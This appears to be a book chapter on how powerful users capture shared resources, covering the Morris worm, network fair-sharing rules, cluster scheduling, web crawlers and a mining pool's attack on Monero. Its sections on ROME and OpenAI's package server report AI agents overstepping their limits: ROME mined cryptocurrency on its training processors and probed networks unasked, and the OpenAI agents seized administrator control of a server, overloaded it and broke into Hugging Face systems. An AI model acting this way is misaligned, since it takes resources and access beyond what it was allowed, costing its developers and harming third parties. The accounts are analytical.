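The usual estimate is that the worm infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. It comes from a television interview on the Thursday evening, when two MIT officials, James Bruce and Jeff Schiller, told a Boston crew that the internet had 60,000 host computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis, who helped analyze the worm at MIT, call that rate "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole internet. Some explained the calculation, but others wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

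MIT's rate, even if correct, may not have held elsewhere, because the proportion of VAX and Sun-3 machines varied from site to site. GAO found no official count of infected machines, partly because no organisation was responsible for counting them. It cites a Harvard researcher who surveyed users over the internet and estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 machines were infected, with losses of between $100,000 and $10 million.

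The lower ends of his ranges look too low. Two government laboratories, NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore, estimated their own losses at a total of $172,500. Paul Flaherty of Stanford reported that the worm had reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If he was right, Stanford alone had more than 1,000 infected machines. The total was probably in the thousands, but the evidence does not allow a more exact figure.

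The Morris worm made many of the machines it infected unusable for a day or two. Even if it infected 6,000, this was not capture in the sense used here, because neither Morris nor anyone else gained the use of them. The worm used their processing time to spread, and owners could always recover a machine by unplugging it and repairing the faults. The case shows that a program can shut users out of their machines simply by making too many copies of itself, even if it contains no instructions to harm those machines.

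### ROME and the mining on its training processors

ROME, an AI agent for programming and similar work, misused processors that were already running its training, so it didn't need to break into them. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the case. The team used reinforcement learning to train ROME, which practised tasks in sandboxes, computer environments meant to be sealed off from everything else. The team's system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, far too many for people to watch.

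The first warning came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which checks network traffic against security rules, flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do large amounts of calculation to earn digital coins. The team first suspected a badly configured server or an outside intruder.

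The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the alert times with its own records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent started the actions that led to the traffic, although it had not been asked to take them and did not need them for any of its tasks. The team reports that the agent had used some of the graphics processors for mining, which took compute away from training and raised the cost of running the system.

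The loss therefore fell on the developers. Their account leaves out how many processors the agent used, how long the mining lasted, how many runs it affected and whether it produced any coins, so we can't tell whether the agent took a few minutes on one processor or a sizeable part of the cluster. The account also describes no investigation by anyone outside the team and includes no logs that other researchers could use to check the team's reading of events.

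The account also does not explain exactly how the mining ended. The team says it afterwards built training examples in which an ordinary task contains a security trap that the agent should avoid. In one, the quickest way to finish a code-editing task is to change protected system files.

The team calls the agent's behaviour "instrumental side effects" of learning to use tools. The evidence published so far doesn't show instrumental convergence, though that wording suggests it. An agent that mined because money would help with its goals would need some way to keep or spend the coins and some goal they would serve, and the team reports neither.

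Other explanations would fit the same facts. The agent might have reproduced mining commands from its training data, or followed instructions hidden in the files it was working on. The team knows that hidden instructions are a danger, since it planted some in its later safety tests. Matching the alerts to the logs is good evidence that the agent's commands produced the traffic, but it can't show why the agent issued them. By the team's account, ROME used compute for something nobody had asked for. That isn't enough to infer a general drive for resources.

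### How agents overloaded OpenAI's package server

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI made a shared server unavailable by using it too much. Agents being trained and tested there often need software packages, which are ready-made code that other programs depend on. OpenAI did not want the agents to fetch packages directly from the internet, so it ran an internal server that kept copies. Many separate jobs relied on that server.

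According to OpenAI's *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), agents taking a cybersecurity test gained administrator control of the package server on 26 June. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity. Staff traced it to the test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents kept up a high volume of activity on the server, and it became unavailable late on 4 July.

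Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time the investigators found that the server was compromised. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI limited the kinds of requests that agents could make to the server. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Later that month, agents in such tests broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

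Despite its resources, OpenAI lost a server to its own test programs, partly because many copies of one model can behave like a single, very large user. Suppose that a server can handle 100 requests a second and that 1,000 agents each send it one request every 20 seconds. The total is 50 requests a second, so the queue formula 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the server's capacity and λ is the request rate, gives an average response time of 20 milliseconds. If one agent doubles its rate, the average rises by about 0.02 milliseconds, which nobody would notice. If all 1,000 double their rates, requests reach the server's full capacity, and in the model the queue grows without limit.

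A thousand people would be unlikely to change their habits together like this, because they work on different things, get stuck at different times and go home in the evening. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to respond to the same obstacle in similar ways, so if a missing package makes one copy retry every few seconds, it may well do the same to hundreds of others. At OpenAI, the agents could also influence one another directly through messages they left on the package server, which contained commands and results for other agents to use.

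Shared infrastructure usually depends on users being busy at different times. If each of 1,000 independent users needs a service 1% of the time, about ten will be using it at any moment, and there will hardly ever be more than 25, so a server built for 30 would seem more than adequate. If the users are copies of one program that all need the service at the same moments, the average is still ten, but the peak is 1,000. An operator who plans from average use could badly underestimate that peak.

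Shared credentials can make the problem harder to see. By design, many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same credential for the package server, so many agents appeared to the server under one name, the reverse of a Sybil attack. A per-user limit would not have worked well, because limiting the shared credential would have slowed all the jobs using it, not just the busy ones, and limiting each agent separately would have let total use grow with the number of copies. After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research jobs.

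The agents came closer to capturing the server through their administrator control than through their heavy use. An administrator can decide who may use a server and on what terms, and the agents had that power from 26 June until OpenAI took the server offline nine days later. OpenAI describes them using it to run commands and exchange information, not to keep other jobs out. The outage did not help them either, because they relied on the same server.

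Staff could also end the agents' control by switching off a machine, and they did so on the day they understood what had happened. They hadn't done it sooner because they had chosen to let the test continue, not because the agents could resist a shutdown. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can overload shared infrastructure, but weak evidence about whether they could keep control of it.

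### Stolen model credits at METR

People noticed the worm and the package server because machines stopped working. Use that stays within capacity is much harder to notice because it doesn't slow anyone down. METR experienced this kind of use in March 2026, after outside attackers, rather than AI agents, stole an API key, which is a code that lets a program use a company's AI models, with the use charged to the key's owner. The attackers took the key from a researcher's personal server that a software fault had left open to the internet.

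METR (2026) reports that the attackers used model credits worth about $600,000 over the next three weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out that this was the commercial value of the credits, not money METR lost, because the models' developer had provided them for free. Although the theft was large for a small organisation, the same sum would have rented only about 600 H100 chips for three weeks at $2 an hour each, a negligible share (roughly 0.004%) of the world's stock.

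Other thieves spend faster and get caught sooner. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that researchers at Google and its security firm Mandiant found a trade in stolen access to AI models. In one case, an attacker made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, about a hundred times the average rate of spending at METR. The attacker was supplying a service that sold unlimited access for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. The service had several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and cancelled their keys, so it had to keep stealing new ones.

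METR gives three reasons why its staff took so long to notice. They often run evaluations that use the models heavily, and testing unreleased models had accustomed them to strange error messages, including meaningless warnings about usage limits. Their internal dashboard did not show every user when requests were running into those limits. And because METR was not paying for the credits, it had no rising bill to notice, and spending had no natural stopping point. At the time, METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

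The theft ended when staff realised that the large increase in use did not come from any evaluation. They traced it to the researcher's server, shut the server down and replaced every credential on it. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can, and monitors them for unusual use.

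## Dividing a network link or a computer cluster among unequal users

Engineers have been writing rules for sharing network links and machines since the 1980s. The rules work well among users of similar strength, but each relies on something that one powerful agent may be able to get around, such as voluntary restraint or an honest count of users.

### The collapse of 1986

In October 1986, the connection between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, which are about 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. A page of 2,000 characters that had taken half a second to send now took nearly seven minutes. This was the first of a series of "congestion collapses" on an internet that had only 10,000 users, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*.

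*Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson and Karels, 1988) traced much of the network's trouble, which no attack had caused, to the way computers ran TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses to check that data has arrived. The receiver confirms each packet, and if the confirmation takes too long, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again. On a busy network, many of those packets were still waiting in a queue. The extra copies lengthened the queue, which delayed more confirmations and triggered more copies. In one recorded transfer, the connection used only 35% of the capacity available to it, and some of the data was sent five times.

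Their remedy gives each sender a window, the number of unconfirmed packets it may have in the network at once. A new connection starts with a window of one and adds one for every confirmation, which doubles the window with each round trip. Once the sender is near the limit of the path, it adds only one packet per round trip. If a packet goes missing, the sender halves its window. Damage in transit is rare on most paths, so a missing packet almost always means a queue somewhere is full.

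This rule also tends to even out the shares. Suppose two senders share a path that holds 60 packets, one with a window of 50 and the other with a window of 10. When the queue overflows, they halve their windows to 25 and 5. Each then adds packets at the same pace until the path is full again, at 40 and 20. After the next loss and recovery, they are at 35 and 25. Halving the windows also halves the gap between them, and adding equal amounts doesn't change it, so the gap shrinks from 40 to 20 to 10. The example assumes that both senders lose packets at the same time and have equal round-trip times.

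Jacobson and Karels tested the new software with four computers sending files over one slow link. With the old software, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were repeats. One sender got 8 kilobytes per second, two got 5 and the fourth got 0.5. About a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. With the new software, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the senders used the whole link. Two of them got 8 kilobytes per second, and the other two got 4.5 because they were sending to machines that still ran older software.

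### Senders who don't slow down

Now suppose that the sender with 50 packets ignores losses. The other sender follows the rule and halves its window from 10 packets to 5. This frees room for five packets, which the two senders fill equally, so the sender that follows the rule ends up with 7.5. Its window shrinks by a quarter at every loss. Ten losses would leave it with about half a packet, although in practice a sender's window does not fall below one.

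Jacobson and Karels wrote that the computers at the ends of a connection can keep traffic within a network's capacity but cannot ensure that senders share that capacity fairly. Only the gateways, where traffic from different senders meets, have enough information to ensure fair sharing.

A user can also take more without breaking the rule. If ten similar connections share a link and one user has opened nine of them, that user gets about nine tenths of the capacity. A user with n connections against one gets a share of n/(n + 1), so 99 connections would get 99%. The user with nine connections is also less sensitive to congestion. A lost packet halves the rate of one connection, which cuts that user's total rate by an eighteenth but would cut the rate of the user with one connection by half.

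### How much BBR takes from older traffic

In 2016, Google published BBR, a replacement for the older rules that make a sender slow down when data is lost. The most widely used of those are Reno, which descends from Jacobson's method, and Cubic. BBR doesn't slow down in response to individual losses. It estimates how fast the path can deliver data and how long a round trip takes when the queues are empty, and sends at the estimated rate. It runs entirely on the sender's side, so Google could introduce it on its own servers without asking the owners of the links or their other users.

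Several groups found that a single BBR connection took about 40% of a link, even against 16 connections using older rules. Those 16 averaged 3.75% each, less than a tenth of BBR's share, when an equal division would have given every connection about 6%. *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) explains why. Once every eight round trips, BBR sends 25% faster than its current estimate of the available bandwidth to test whether the path can take more. On a full link, this causes every connection to lose data. The older connections slow down in response but BBR doesn't, so more of its data gets through than before and it raises its estimate.

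It stops only because of a cap on unconfirmed data, which Google had included as a safety measure for a different problem. The cap is twice the estimated rate multiplied by the estimated round-trip time. Call the speed of the link c, the length of its full queue q, and the combined share of the older connections p. BBR's estimate of its own rate is then (1 − p)c. To measure the round trip, it briefly stops sending so that its packets leave the queue, but the others' packets are still there and cause a delay of pq/c. If that delay is much longer than the journey itself, the cap is

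2 × (1 − p)c × pq/c = 2p(1 − p)q.

BBR expands until its own part of the queue, (1 − p)q, equals the cap, which happens when p = 1/2. It therefore takes up to half of the link, though its pauses every ten seconds lower the average. The formula does not include the number of competing connections, so BBR takes about the same share whether it competes with one connection or sixteen.

Ware and colleagues checked this by doubling the cap. Their formula predicted that BBR would then take up to three quarters of the queue, and it did. They expect that BBR would take the entire link without a cap. These results are for long queues on a 10-megabit-per-second link. When the queue can hold only as much data as the path, their fuller formula predicts that the older connections get nothing.

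Google has since revised BBR twice. The second version, released in 2019, slows down after heavy packet loss. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that it generally got less than its fair share when competing with a single connection using an older algorithm. The third version, from 2023, keeps looking for spare capacity after a loss until losses pass a set threshold. Researchers disagree about how fairly this version shares. *Promises and Potential of BBRv3* (Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues, 2024) found it nearly as unfair to Cubic as the first version, and most unfair when queues were short. Sarpkaya and colleagues found that it got close to its fair share when queues were short, and less than its fair share against Cubic when queues were long.

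Sarpkaya and colleagues think the difference comes from the round-trip time, which was 100 milliseconds in the earlier test and 30 to 40 in theirs. Cubic takes longer to recover from a loss when round trips are long, which gives BBR time to take over. This is plausible, but it means nobody can state BBR's share without specifying the network.

Some routers warn senders of congestion by marking packets instead of dropping them, and this setting matters even more. In *BBRv3 in the public Internet*, Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues (2024) found that with marking on, a single BBRv3 connection took more than about 99% of the capacity from five Cubic connections. They note that BBRv3 is now the default for google.com and YouTube. A later study, *BBRv3 Startup Behavior*, found that when BBRv3 connections compete with each other, those that get a larger share at the start tend to keep it.

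Google's revisions suggest that it wanted BBR to share links, not to push others out. But the first version shows how much one large sender can change the division of links it doesn't own. The other users had no say in the change, and their losses were limited by a safety cap that BBR's designers had added for another reason.

### Enforcing shares at the link

A router can enforce fair shares itself, but most routers in the 1980s served packets in order of arrival, which gives the most capacity to whoever sends the most. Suppose a link carries 100 packets a second, nine users send 10 each, and a tenth sends 910. If nobody slows down, one packet in ten gets through, so the tenth user gets 91% of the link and the others get one packet a second each.

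In *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*, Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989) point out that a single sender can capture as much of the line as it likes under this system. They built on a proposal by the engineer John Nagle, in which the router keeps a separate queue for each sender and takes one packet from each in turn. The tenth user in the example would then get 10 packets a second like everyone else, and its other 900 would pile up in its own queue until the router dropped them.

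Nagle's version has a loophole, because a sender with packets of 1,500 bytes gets fifteen times as much data through as one with packets of 100 bytes. To close it, Demers and colleagues imagine a router that sends one bit from each queue in turn. Each packet gets a finishing number F, the round in which its last bit would leave:

F = max(F of the sender's previous packet, current round) + packet length in bits.

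The real router sends whole packets, always choosing the one with the lowest number. If one sender has a packet of 1,000 bits waiting and another has ten packets of 100 bits, most of the small packets go first, and both senders get the same amount of data through. No sender is ever more than one maximum-size packet ahead of or behind where it would be with the imaginary router.

Max-min fairness gives nobody more than they ask for, and makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. If three users of a link with a capacity of 12 ask for 2, 8 and 20, they get 2, 5 and 5. A user who asks for no more than an equal share gets the full amount, however much the others ask for.

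This solves the flooding problem, but the router still needs a definition of "user" to sort packets by. Demers and colleagues found a weakness in every definition they considered. Giving each sending computer an equal share would restrict a file server that has good reason to send a lot. Giving each receiver an equal share would let anyone use up a victim's share by sending it junk. If every running program got a share, people would run more programs. They settled on pairs of sender and receiver as the best compromise, but admitted that a malicious sender could still crowd others out by sending packets to many destinations.

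The user with nine connections therefore does just as well under fair queueing if the router treats each connection as a user. *why fair sharing?* (Wroclawski, 2007) quotes a mailing-list discussion in which the network researcher Sergey Gorinsky argued that fairness should apply to the people behind the traffic, which would require a very different kind of network.

### Briscoe's objection

Briscoe's 2007 polemic *Flow Rate Fairness* argues that engineers had been dividing the wrong thing among the wrong parties. A flow is a single transfer of data between two programs, and Briscoe sees no reason to give each one an equal share. He compares this to calling food rations fair because all the boxes are the same size, no matter how many boxes each person gets. Anyone can gain by opening more flows than others or by keeping them open longer. By 2007, file-sharing programs were doing both while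 using TCP in the approved way.

He proposes to measure how much congestion each user causes. If two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a line that carries 450, the line drops a tenth of the data. Over half a second, the first user is responsible for 10 kilobits of lost data and the second for 15. The second user's figure would still be 15 if it split its traffic among thirty connections. If the line is equally congested, someone who sends all day builds up a larger total than someone who sends for a minute. Sending at night on an empty line adds nothing to the total, because it takes no capacity away from anyone else.

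The natural place to keep this account is where a customer connects to an internet provider, because a flow there can be tied to somebody who pays a bill. This would make false identities expensive, since each would need its own connection. It would not stop an intruder who had taken over ten thousand home computers, because each computer would already have a connection in its owner's name, paid for.

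Briscoe's criticism of flow fairness is convincing when one user can open thousands of flows, but his replacement is harder to introduce. According to a document from the Network Working Group, which publishes internet standards and related papers, fairness based on cost could require more complex economic relationships among internet providers and between providers and users, while rough equality between flows is a suitable goal for ordinary traffic. Briscoe's scheme would also let users cause as much congestion as they had paid for, so a rich user could still take most of a link by paying for it.

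### Sharing processors and memory

A cluster is harder to divide than a link because programs need several resources at once. One program may need a lot of memory and little processing, and another the reverse. If each user gets half the memory and half the processing, some of both goes unused.

Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed a solution in *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011). A user's dominant resource is the one it uses the largest fraction of, and the rule equalises those fractions across users. In their example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, or 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, or 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors.

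The scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, always runs the next task from the user whose dominant share is smaller. If A goes first, the allocation runs as follows.

| Next task goes to | A's share of memory | B's share of processors | Processors in use | Memory in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/9 | 0 | 1 | 4 GB |
| B | 2/9 | 1/3 | 4 | 5 GB |
| A | 4/9 | 1/3 | 5 | 9 GB |
| B | 4/9 | 2/3 | 8 | 10 GB |
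| A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 9 | 14 GB |

A runs three tasks and B runs two, and each holds two thirds of the resource it needs most. If each had instead received half the cluster (4.5 processors and 9 gigabytes), A could have run only two tasks and B only one.

The rule is strategy-proof, meaning a user can't get more tasks done by lying about what they need. Suppose A claims that each of its tasks needs 3 processors instead of 1. The scheduler then sets aside 3 processors for every task, so the cluster has room for only three tasks. B gets at least one of them, so A runs at most two, rather than the three it would have run by telling the truth.

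But strategy-proofness only prevents users from gaining by lying about their needs. They can still gain by posing as several users. Suppose A opens a second account and submits the same kind of task from both. The scheduler now balances three users, giving two tasks to each of A's accounts and one to B. The remaining 2 processors and 1 gigabyte are too little for another task of either kind. A now runs four tasks instead of three, and B runs one instead of two.

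The effect grows with more accounts. If tasks could be divided into fractions, nine accounts would give A 98% of the memory and leave B with 11% of the processors. About 40% of the processors would sit idle because no memory would be left to run anything on them. A quota per account has the same weakness, since a user with ten accounts gets ten quotas. An operator can resist this by tying accounts to employees or paying customers, but an AI system that can obtain many valid accounts would pass that check.

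Counting by account can also fail in the opposite case, when many agents share one credential, as they did on OpenAI's package server. Both failures happen because the rule divides the resource among accounts that don't match one-to-one with the agents using it.

### Selling machine time

Prices avoid this problem because an agent with $1,000 can buy as much machine time from one account as from a hundred accounts with $10 each. In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed running computers as markets. Programs would bid for processor time and pay rent for the memory they occupied. A program with urgent work could bid more, and one that took up memory without earning anything would eventually run out of money and lose its space. The market would allocate resources without a central scheduler that had information about each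 program's purpose.

The richest program can buy everything, but doing so may not be in its interest. Suppose a cluster sells 100 hours of machine time a day, in whole hours and at a single price. Nine users have $10 a day each and buy as many hours as they can afford. A tenth user has several thousand dollars. To push the others down to a given number of hours, it must bid the price up until they can't afford one more, and pay that price for all its own hours too.

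| Hours left for each of the nine | Price per hour, just above | Hours the rich user gets | Its daily cost | Its gain if an hour is worth $12 to it | Its gain if an hour is worth $70 to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2.50 | 73 | $183 | $694 | $4,928 |
| 2 | $3.33 | 82 | $273 | $711 | $5,467 |
| 1 | $5.00 | 91 | $455 | $637 | $5,915 |
| 0 | $10.00 | 100 | $1,000 | $200 | $6,000 |

A rich user that makes $12 from an hour does best to leave the others two hours each. It could afford to shut them out, but would gain much less. If it makes $70 from an hour, it does best to buy everything, and the switch happens at about $61. Whether an agent shuts others out therefore depends on how much it can do with an hour as well as on its wealth, and a capable AI system might do far more with an hour than its rivals.

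The market has one advantage over a quota that an agent has evaded, because it gives the cluster's owner money to buy more machines. If the owner can add them quickly, the price falls and the nine users can come back. The nine stay out if new machines take years to arrive or the rich user buys those too. The owner could instead give every user a small allowance that nobody else can buy, and sell the rest. That would protect the nine, but the owner would again have to know who counts as a user.

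### Crawlers on the open web

On the open web, the main rule for heavy users is voluntary. A site can publish a text file called robots.txt that lists the pages it wants automated programs to leave alone, but the file doesn't block programs that ignore it. Search engines had reason to respect it because sites wanted to appear in their results and the search engines wanted to stay welcome. Companies that collect text and images for AI systems have less to lose by ignoring it, since they may send few visitors back to the sites.

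Their programs, called crawlers, can cost a site far more per visit than human readers do. In 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that automated programs accounted for a minority of its page views but most of its costliest traffic. This is because sites cache popular pages, keeping copies on servers close to readers, where they are cheap to deliver. People mostly read those pages, while a crawler requests every page, including rarely read ones that have to come from the central servers.

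Suppose that delivering a cached page takes 1 unit of work and delivering any other page takes 10. Of every 100 requests, 90 come from people, who ask for a cached page 95% of the time, and 10 come from crawlers that ask only for pages outside the cache. Serving the people takes about 130 units of work and serving the crawlers takes 100. The crawlers make a tenth of the requests but cause 43% of the work, so a site that counted only requests would badly underestimate their load.

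Site operators first tried blocking crawlers by name and limiting the number of requests from each internet address. Both methods work against crawlers that give their real names. A crawler can get around them by sending an ordinary browser's name and spreading its requests over thousands of addresses, much as a user might open extra accounts to get around a per-user limit. Limits tight enough to catch it would also block some readers, because many people in an office or on a mobile network may share one address.

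Some operators therefore require visitors' computers to do some work. Anubis, a free program that many small software projects adopted in 2025, makes a visitor's browser solve a short mathematical puzzle before it can see the site. One puzzle is a slight nuisance to a person, but the work is supposed to add up for a crawler. If a site demanded a second of processor time for every page, a crawler fetching ten million pages would need about 2,800 processor-hours, which would cost around $140 at five cents an hour. That might deter a hobbyist, but not a company that spends billions on computing. Such puzzles are most useful against crawlers that can't run them at all, or whose owners haven't noticed them yet.

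Larger intermediaries have more leverage. In 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers and to test a system in which crawlers pay for each page. Because it sees requests to many sites, it can recognise a crawler whose traffic to any single site would look harmless. Sites that rely on Cloudflare get better protection, but they give one company more control over who can read the web.

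The load comes from many firms, none of which has captured the sites they crawl, so the problem is closer to overuse of Hardin's pasture than to capture by a single dominant user. Limits on each firm may therefore not be enough. If fifty firms each demanded 3% of a site's capacity, each would stay within a 5% limit, but their total demand would be 150% of capacity.

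## A mining pool's attempt to dominate the Monero network

In some digital currencies, an agent with more than half of the computing power behind the currency can decide whose payments go through, whereas a user who takes 60% of a network link's capacity still leaves 40% for everyone else. In 2025, a project called Qubic tried to gain a majority of the computing power behind Monero, a currency designed to keep payments private. Independent measurements suggest that it never held a majority for even a day, but it still undid other people's payments with roughly a quarter to a third of the power.

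### How computing power decides which payments stand

A digital currency needs a record of who has paid whom, or people could spend the same coin twice. A bank keeps this record for its customers, while Bitcoin and Monero rely on miners, the people and companies whose computers maintain the record under a scheme called proof of work.

*Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) describes how mining works in Bitcoin. Miners gather recent payments into a block and race to solve a puzzle that computers can solve only by trial and error. The winner adds its block to the chain of earlier blocks and collects new coins and fees. A miner with 10% of the computing power finds about 10% of the blocks, no matter how many false identities it uses. Each network adjusts the difficulty of its puzzles so that miners find a block about every ten minutes in Bitcoin and every two minutes in Monero.

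Sometimes two miners extend the same block at nearly the same time, and the chain splits into two branches. Miners then build on whichever branch has taken more computing work, usually the longer one, and abandon the other. The abandoned blocks are called orphans, and the miners who found them earn nothing for them. If the winning branch replaces blocks that the network had already accepted, the change is called a reorganisation.

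This rule lets a majority take over. An agent with more than half of the computing power can ignore everyone else's blocks, because its branch will eventually be longer. It then collects all the rewards and can keep any payment out of the record. It can also pay a merchant, wait for the goods and then publish a branch that omits the payment. It can't spend other people's coins, since that requires the owner's cryptographic key.

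### The chance of reversing a payment

Merchants protect themselves by waiting until miners have added several blocks on top of a payment. Suppose an attacker has a share q of the power and its secret branch is one block behind the public one. Let r be the chance that it ever catches up. With probability q it finds the next block and draws level. Otherwise it is two blocks behind and has to make up one block twice, which has a chance of r². So

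r = q + (1 − q)r².

The equation has two solutions, 1 and q/(1 − q). The second applies when q is below one half, so an attacker that starts z blocks behind catches up with probability

(q/(1 − q))^z.

An attacker with 40% of the network's hash rate that is six blocks behind has about an 8.8% chance of ever catching up. An attacker with half the hash rate or more always catches up if it keeps mining.

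A merchant who waits for six blocks is in more danger than this suggests, because the attacker can start its secret branch when it makes the payment. With 40% of the computing power, the attacker finds four blocks on average while the others find six, so it is about two behind. Friedenbach (2014), a Bitcoin developer, put the attacker's chance of success at 50.4%, using a fuller formula that allows for its luck while the merchant waits.

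### How a minority can take more than its share

Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and divide the rewards. Eyal and Sirer showed that, contrary to common belief, a pool with less than half of the network's computing power can do better by breaking the rules than by following them. They call the method selfish mining.

The pool keeps its new blocks secret and builds on them, while everyone else extends the public branch. If the pool gets two blocks ahead, it safely waits until the others are within one block, then publishes its longer branch, which orphans their recent blocks.

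The pool is at risk only when it has a single hidden block. If another miner finds a block at that point, the pool publishes its own at once, and the two compete. The fraction of the other miners' power that builds on the pool's block in such a tie is called γ. Selfish mining earns the pool more than its fair share of the rewards if its share of the power is above

(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ).

If no other miners build on the pool's block, γ is 0 and the threshold is one third. The threshold falls to a quarter if half of them do, and to zero if all of them do. Eyal and Sirer thought a pool could push γ close to 1 with a Sybil attack, by flooding the network with fake miners that pass on the pool's blocks and ignore rival ones. They proposed that miners choose at random between equally long branches, which would hold γ at one half.

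The table is calculated from the two formulas, with γ = 0.

| Share of computing power | Chance of catching up from six blocks behind | Share of rewards from selfish mining |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02% | 13% |
| 30% | 0.6% | 27% |
| 33.3% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 8.8% | 48% |
| 45% | 30% | 65% |
| 49% | 79% | 90% |
| 50% or more | 100% | 100% |

A pool with 30% of the mining power earns less than its fair share by withholding blocks, while one with 40% earns a fifth more. The advantage begins at a third of the mining power and grows quickly, and a pool with half has complete control. This advantage comes from the currency's rule for choosing between branches of the blockchain. Holding half of the world's AI compute would not give the holder control of the other half in this way.

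Eyal and Sirer expected a pool above the threshold to keep growing, because each member would earn more as it did. Withholding blocks also wastes some of the pool's own work, so it becomes profitable only after the network has made the puzzles easier to compensate for the lost blocks. Bitcoin makes this adjustment about every two weeks, but Monero makes it continually, so a selfish miner there bears the loss for less time.

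### How Qubic recruited Monero's miners

Qubic, a blockchain network led by Sergey Ivancheglo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency IOTA, attracted miners by offering them more than they could earn by mining Monero in the usual way. The miners used their processors to mine Monero through Qubic's pool, and Qubic paid them in its own token, QUBIC. It sold the Monero they mined and used the money to buy QUBIC tokens and destroy them, which was meant to raise the token's price. According to Digital Money Box's *Monero Faces 51% Attack Risk as Qubic Claims Network Dominance*, Qubic said that at its peak this was three times as profitable as ordinary mining.

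The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* (2025) reports that Qubic's share of Monero's computing power rose from under 2% on 18 May to more than 27%. Qubic was briefly the largest pool, then fell to seventh after a backlash from Monero's users. Ivancheglo announced that Qubic would try to hold 51% during August as an "economic demo". He denied any malicious intent but warned that Qubic might reject other pools' blocks. He also said Qubic would stop reporting its share, so outsiders would have to work it out.

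Monero was an easy target partly because its mining puzzle runs well on ordinary processors. Its designers wanted anyone with a computer to be able to mine, but this also lets machines bought for other work switch to Monero and back. The network is also small. Ved estimates in *Monero’s Stress Test & The Risks to PoW Security* that it issues about 430 new coins a day, worth around $120,000. To lure away half of the miners, a rival would have to match their earnings of about $60,000 a day, and could recover most of that by selling the coins they mined.

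Estimates of the cost of controlling a majority of Monero's mining power varied widely. Dan Dadybayo, a researcher at a company that makes cryptocurrency wallets, told The Block that it would take $7,000 to $10,000 a day. Charles Guillemet of Ledger, another wallet maker, put the cost at $75 million a day. Dadybayo's figure is plausible if it means the extra pay needed to attract miners, minus what the pool earns by selling the coins they mine. Guillemet's is more than 600 times what all of Monero's miners earned in a day, and it is hard to see why a rival would have to spend that much to outbid them.

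### The claim of a majority

On 12 August, Qubic (2025) announced in a press release that it had reached over 51% of Monero's computing power. Qubic noted that it was then worth $300 million and Monero $6 billion. It also said it had used selfish mining. A pool with a majority doesn't need this method, because it can ignore other miners' blocks.

According to Rekt's *Hashrate Heist or Hype?*, the claim rested on a stretch of 122 blocks, of which Qubic had mined 63, or 51.6%. That is only about four hours of mining, and luck has a large effect over short periods. A pool with a 35% chance of winning each block will find more than half of the 30 blocks in an hour about 3% of the time, or about five hours a week. Counting accepted blocks also exaggerates a selfish miner's share of the computing power, because selfish mining orphans some of the other miners' blocks. With γ = 0, a pool can mine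 half of the accepted blocks with only about 41% of the network's computing power.

Members of the Qubic community paid Deshe, one of the project's harshest critics, to check the claim. In *The Qubic Minority Report*, he used a key supplied by Ivancheglo and found that Qubic had mined 250 of the 699 blocks accepted in the 24 hours to noon on 12 August, or 36%. He concluded that Qubic had at least 28% of the mining power, probably more than 30%, and that a majority was implausible.

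*Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) provides the most thorough measurements, covering August to mid-October. Monero hides who receives a mining reward, so Lee and Kim combined network records with data from volunteers who were watching Qubic's pool, then checked the results against keys that Qubic published at the end of each week. Qubic had mined 13,782 of the 58,944 blocks they observed, or 23.4%. Its share came close to 50% in some hours and briefly passed it in a few, but never reached 51% over a day or a week. Lee and Kim may have missed some orphaned blocks, but probably too few to hide a lasting majority.

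### Why selfish mining didn't pay

Lee and Kim identified ten periods in which Qubic was probably withholding blocks. Its share of the network's mining power averaged 28.3% during them. When one of its blocks tied with another miner's, few other miners built on Qubic's, probably because it reached them later. γ was therefore close to zero, which put the threshold at about one third. Qubic's share was slightly above the threshold in five of the ten periods, but it was only 26% in the longest, which lasted about ten days.

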